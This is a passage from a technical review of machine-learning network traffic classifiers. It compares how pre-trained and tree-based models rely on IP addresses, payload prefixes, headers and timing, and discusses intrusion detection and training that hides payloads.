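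The choice of questions probably explains part of the address reliance. Two of the eight question types have an address as the answer, which trains the encoder to store addresses in a form that a small network can easily extract. No question covers the TCP flags or the window size. Without addresses, LightGBM still reaches 40.6%, three times Pcap-Encoder's score, so those fields and others contain useful information that the frozen encoder apparently does not pass on.

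A second sign of the same dependence comes from *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (Lin, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Pcap-Encoder's Macro-F1 was either 0.50 or 0.90 depending on whether the address fields were set to zero. The paper doesn't say which score belongs to which condition, but the lower one is presumably without addresses.

The addresses also account for much of Pcap-Encoder's lead over other models. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Pcap-Encoder received real IP addresses, while ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba, netFound and TrafficFormer did not. With all encoders frozen, Pcap-Encoder without addresses scored 13.0% on the websites and 52.5% on the applications, below TrafficFormer's 24.0% and 54.4% but above the other four models.

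Fine-tuning the encoder seems to make up for much of the loss. Liu and colleagues masked addresses and ports, fine-tuned Pcap-Encoder, and labelled each flow by a vote over its first five packets. The model scored 61.9% on the websites, not far below the 68.1% that Zhao and colleagues obtained from the same kind of vote with a frozen encoder and real addresses.

### Simple models on chosen fields

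LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues gave it a table of header fields, including addresses, ports, lengths, flags, checksums, window size and sequence numbers. With a per-flow split, it scored 82.4% on the websites, almost 19 points more than Pcap-Encoder. On the applications, it scored 82.6% with addresses and 74.5% without them, so it also depends on addresses, but much less for the applications than for the websites.

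Such a table lets a developer see what the model receives and delete a column. A deleted field can still leave traces in other fields. For example, the IP checksum is a sum over the whole header, including the addresses. A decision tree is unlikely to recover the addresses from that sum, but a careful tester would delete the checksum as well.

Simple models rely on shortcuts as readily as large ones. When Zhao and colleagues assigned packets to training and test data at random, a random forest identified 98.9% of the website packets correctly, and parts of the IP addresses were its most important features. Without the addresses, it still identified 92.6% correctly, and sequence and acknowledgement numbers became the most important features. The list of important features made this reliance easy to see, whereas with a model that takes raw bytes as input, the researchers had to randomize fields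 and rerun the model to find it.

Simple models are also far faster. On the 16 applications, the random forest took 22 seconds to train and validate and 5 seconds to test. The pre-trained models took between 2 and 500 times as long to train. netFound was the slowest to test, taking about 2,000 times as long as the random forest, and Pcap-Encoder was the second slowest. Special hardware can narrow the gap. Lin, Meng and colleagues built a byte-level model called Nepco for a network card with its own processors, and cut the delay by a factor of up to 328 compared with existing pre-trained models on the same card.

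An even simpler classifier ignores most of the header. In *Lightweight Traffic Classification*, Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek describe each flow by the size, direction and time gap of each of its first ten packets, 30 numbers in all. A new flow gets the label of the training flow with the smallest total difference across these numbers, with time gaps measured in units of ten milliseconds. Sizes dominate because a packet going the other way adds only 2 to the total, the same as a size difference of two bytes.

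This method roughly matched or beat the best published accuracy on six of nine tasks. This is limited evidence against using payloads, because most of the published models it was compared with did not read them either. Only the two ISCXVPN2016 tasks included a comparison with a model that did, and there the simple method was about 7 points behind (72.5% against 79.9% on applications). Pesek and colleagues attribute the gap to the other model's use of payloads. Most sessions in that dataset count as unencrypted, so the advantage could come from readable text that modern traffic no longer contains.

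The high scores are also weak evidence of performance on new traffic. Pesek and colleagues found that training on only 1% of the data typically lowered scores by less than 3 points, which suggests that many flows in these datasets are near copies of one another. A random split puts near copies in both the training and test sets, even if each flow is kept whole, because the copies are separate flows.

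### Intrusion detection from headers

PLM-NIDS, Sharma's header-only detector, describes each packet with nine tokens: direction, length, time since the previous packet, time to live, protocol, two ports, TCP flags and a separator. It sorts lengths and times between packets into 32 ranges each and uses a simple calculation to assign each port number to one of 64 groups. The vocabulary has 227 tokens.

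The model first learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones, using only the traffic recorded on the Monday of CIC-IDS2017, when there were no attacks. It then scores a new flow by its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. The detector treats a flow as suspicious if its perplexity is higher than that of 95% of ordinary Monday flows. A second version of the detector also trains on labelled flows.

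Of the alarms from the labelled version, 97.7% concern flows labelled as attacks, but 83% of the test flows have that label because Sharma labelled whole days. The detector flags 42% of the flows labelled as attacks and 4.9% of the Monday flows. At those rates, the hypothetical network described earlier, with 100 hostile flows among a million each day, would have 42 correct alarms and about 49,000 false ones daily.

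The results for individual days suggest that the detector, although it no longer depends on payloads, does depend on traffic staying the same from day to day. The unlabelled version flagged 54% of Friday's flows, although by the paper's breakdown only 20% of them were attacks. Even if it caught every attack, at least 34% of all Friday flows were false alarms, which is more than two fifths of that day's ordinary traffic. On Monday the rate was about 5%. Since this version used no labels, the likely reason is that Friday's ordinary traffic differed from Monday's.

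Sharma tested the design on one dataset and had not finished most of the experiments that would show which parts of it matter. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against header-only intrusion detection in general. A detector with correct labels for each flow might do much better.

### Short payload prefixes

As a compromise, netFound keeps only the first 12 bytes of each payload and Traffic-MoE the first 40, since protocols put their readable fields at the start. Zhou and colleagues tried several lengths for Traffic-MoE and found that performance generally improved from 10 to 40 bytes and then levelled off. Their explanation is that informative fields such as TLS record headers and cipher identifiers come first, and the rest of the payload is mostly ciphertext.

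The layout of TLS supports only part of that explanation. In a Client Hello or a Server Hello, netFound's 12 bytes end with the first byte of the 32-byte random value. The session identifier that follows the random value usually takes another 33 bytes, including its length, which puts the first cipher identifier after byte 76. A 40-byte prefix ends inside the random value, so it adds no readable handshake field to those 12 bytes.

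In later packets, very short TLS records may place a few extra record headers between bytes 12 and 40. Apart from that, the improvement up to 40 bytes probably comes from protocols other than TLS, including unencrypted ones, which make up much of the other datasets in the test. If an operator's traffic is nearly all TLS, 12 bytes may work about as well as 40.

Zhou and colleagues also ran Traffic-MoE with headers alone and with payloads alone. The header input contains the packet and payload lengths, direction, flags, protocol and time gap, but no addresses, ports or sequence numbers. These are the Macro-F1 scores in per cent, all with whole sessions on one side of the split:

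| Dataset | Both | Headers only | Payload only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherSpectrum (TLS 1.3) | 93.1 | 92.3 | 49.0 |
| ISCXVPN2016, with and without VPN | 83.3 | 80.9 | 56.5 |
| CICIoMT2024 (attacks on medical devices) | 88.4 | 84.8 | 42.1 |
| ISCXTor2016, without Tor | 89.0 | 82.9 | 74.6 |
| ISCXTor2016, with Tor | 80.7 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

The payload prefix adds less than a point on CipherSpectrum, where all sessions use TLS 1.3, and between 2 and 6 points on the next three datasets, where more of the payload is readable. The 11-point gain on Tor traffic does not fit this pattern, but that dataset has only about 2,000 sessions, so chance may play a part. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the model for each input. If they did not, the gaps overstate how much worse a model trained without the payload would do.

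Traffic-MoE depends heavily on timing instead. When Zhou and colleagues masked the time gaps between packets, its Macro-F1 on CipherSpectrum fell to 58%, compared with 50% when they masked packet lengths. Timing varies with congestion and distance, and *Rosetta*, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that TCP behaviour can change the observed shape of the same TLS traffic from one network to another. A model like this may therefore need retraining when it is moved to another network, even if every header field is available.

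AppScanner, a conventional method that uses a random forest on 54 statistics of each flow, did almost as well on CipherSpectrum, reaching 92.7% in the same comparison. On the medical device data it reached 64.0%, against 88.4% for Traffic-MoE. Traffic-MoE scored 84.8% there with headers alone, so the payload is not the main reason for that gap.

### AlignTraffic and contrastive training

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to use the visible payload fields better. AlignTraffic has two encoders. ByteBERT predicts hidden bytes from the bytes on both sides. TrafficDCNet predicts each byte from the earlier ones and learns to group bytes into chunks without being given the positions where protocol fields begin. It starts a new chunk where its internal description of the data changes sharply, and it does this twice, for an average of about nine bytes per chunk.

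Contrastive training then teaches the two encoders to agree. In simplified form, if ByteBERT gives flow $i$ the embedding $h_i$ and TrafficDCNet gives flow $j$ the embedding $g_j$, the loss for flow $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot g_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i\cdot g_j/\tau)}$$

All embeddings have length 1, so the products are cosine similarities. The loss is small if flow $i$'s two embeddings resemble each other more than they resemble those of other flows. The constant $\tau$, here 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. If a flow's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.8 and their similarity to the only other flow is 0.5, the fraction is 98.6%. If the similarity to the other flow is 0.75, the fraction drops to 67%, and training pushes the two flows' embeddings further apart.

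Another part of the training shows the model pairs of embeddings, some from the same flow and some from two similar flows, and has it decide which pairs belong together. Liu and colleagues also kept the task of predicting hidden bytes. With a frozen encoder and a per-flow split, removing parts of the training had these effects on the 120 websites:

| Training | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 64.2 |
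| Without the contrastive loss | 53.9 |
| Without the pair-matching task | 50.0 |
| Without both | 46.9 |
| Without predicting hidden bytes | 30.0 |

Contrastive training clearly helps, but byte prediction, which works mainly in the visible payload fields, matters most. The differences are smaller after fine-tuning. On this dataset, the published fine-tuned scores for the version without pair matching and the version without byte prediction are identical (80.76%), which may be a copying error.

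Nothing in this training discourages payload reliance. In many uses of contrastive learning, the two views are altered copies of one sample, and the model learns to ignore whatever the alteration changed. Liu and colleagues left the traffic unaltered because changing bytes can break the protocol structure or remove useful information. Since both encoders read the same traffic, the loss rewards any feature that distinguishes one flow from another. In principle, that includes arbitrary ciphertext, which is unique to each flow but useless for classification.

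AlignTraffic lost almost 30 points when Liu and colleagues shuffled the payload of the server's first packet. With the payload intact and addresses and ports masked, it was the strongest model in their comparison. It scored 89.2% on website flows, compared with 58.5% for the best of three tree-based models given header fields and parsed TLS fields.

That 31-point lead probably overstates the difference. The same kind of tree-based model scored 63.7% on single packets, so it did worse with five packets despite having more information, perhaps because there were too few training flows for so many columns. The gap in accuracy is only 12 points (90.4% against 78.1%). AlignTraffic is also larger and slower than ET-BERT, with 396 million parameters against 161 million and an inference time of 63 milliseconds against 18.

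### Training with hidden payloads

Developers can also leave the payload in the input but make it unreliable during training. If they hide it in a share $q$ of the training samples, the loss becomes

$$L=(1-q)\,L_{\text{payload intact}}+q\,L_{\text{payload hidden}}$$

A model that uses only the payload does badly on the second term, so training pushes it to learn from the headers too. The effect depends on what replaces the payload. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally common websites. A header clue is right 90% of the time, and a payload clue is always right if the payload is intact.

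If the developers blank the payload during training, the model can learn to detect when it is missing, using the payload clue when there is one and the header clue otherwise. Its accuracy is then 100% on intact traffic and 90% on the rest. An ordinary model that had learned only the payload clue would have to guess when the payload was missing, with 50% accuracy. The training therefore raises accuracy on traffic without payloads by 40 points and doesn't lower it on intact traffic.

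If they use a random payload clue instead, the model cannot tell a false clue from a real one. Over the whole training set, the payload clue is right with probability $1-q/2$. When the two clues disagree, the better choice is the one that is right more often, so the model should trust the header if

$$0.9 > 1-\frac{q}{2}, \quad\text{that is, if } q>0.2$$

When a quarter of the payloads are replaced, the best model follows the header whenever the header and payload disagree, and it is right 90% of the time on all traffic. Its accuracy rises 40 points on false payloads but falls 10 points on intact ones. When a tenth are replaced, the best model still follows the payload and its accuracy does not improve. Blanking suits networks where payloads may be missing, while random replacement offers some protection against misleading payloads.

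The mixed training in *RepTC* recovered most of the performance lost to inserted random bytes but lowered scores on unaltered traffic. This result only roughly indicates how much hiding payloads would reduce performance, because the inserted bytes did not replace the payloads.

TrafficFormer applies a similar idea to header fields, randomizing some of them, such as timestamps, in its training data. Zhao and colleagues tested it on single website packets. Its accuracy was 43.7% with a per-flow split and 86.0% with the leaky random packet split, compared with 28.0% and 97.4% for ET-BERT. TrafficFormer thus did better than ET-BERT on the per-flow split, where the shortcuts were useless, and gained less from them on the random split, as would be expected if the randomization helped. But the two models also differ in their pre-training and in the header fields they receive, so the comparison does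 not isolate the effect of randomization.

### Keeping or dropping the visible fields

The best argument for keeping the visible payload fields is that they contain information the headers lack. Two sets of experiments with tree-based models give a rough idea of how much. On single packets from the 120 websites, LightGBM scored 40.6% using header fields without IP addresses. Liu and colleagues trained models without addresses or ports but also gave them TLS record lengths and the contents of the Server Hello, and the best scored 63.7%. Both studies used a per-flow split on the same dataset, but other differences between them may account for some of the 23-point gap.

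Designers may drop payloads because the operator does not control whether they will remain available. Handshakes can be missing or shortened, and Encrypted Client Hello hides server names. A header-only model is unaffected by these changes as long as packet sizes and timing stay about the same. It can also run on truncated recordings, and Sharma points out that it avoids legal restrictions on capturing contents.

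Keeping the fields makes sense on a company or campus network where the operator records complete packets from the start of each connection, most traffic is TLS over TCP, and new labels are available often enough to retrain regularly. A parser can extract the record lengths, cipher and extensions as named fields and discard the ciphertext. It can also mark absent fields as missing, which is not possible with raw bytes.

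Dropping payloads is safer on a backbone link that stores only headers, for recordings that often start mid-connection, and for a model that has to run for years without new labels. Traffic-MoE's results on CipherSpectrum suggest that this can lower the score by less than a point when all sessions use TLS 1.3 and the model has good length and timing data. AlignTraffic's results suggest that the drop can be much larger with 120 websites and only five packets.

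An operator with mixed traffic could train one model that uses payloads and one that uses only headers, and have software choose between them for each flow. The IP header gives the packet's original length, so the software can calculate how many payload bytes there should be and compare this with the number recorded. If bytes are missing, or if the first payload does not begin with a TLS handshake record, the software sends the flow to the header-only model.
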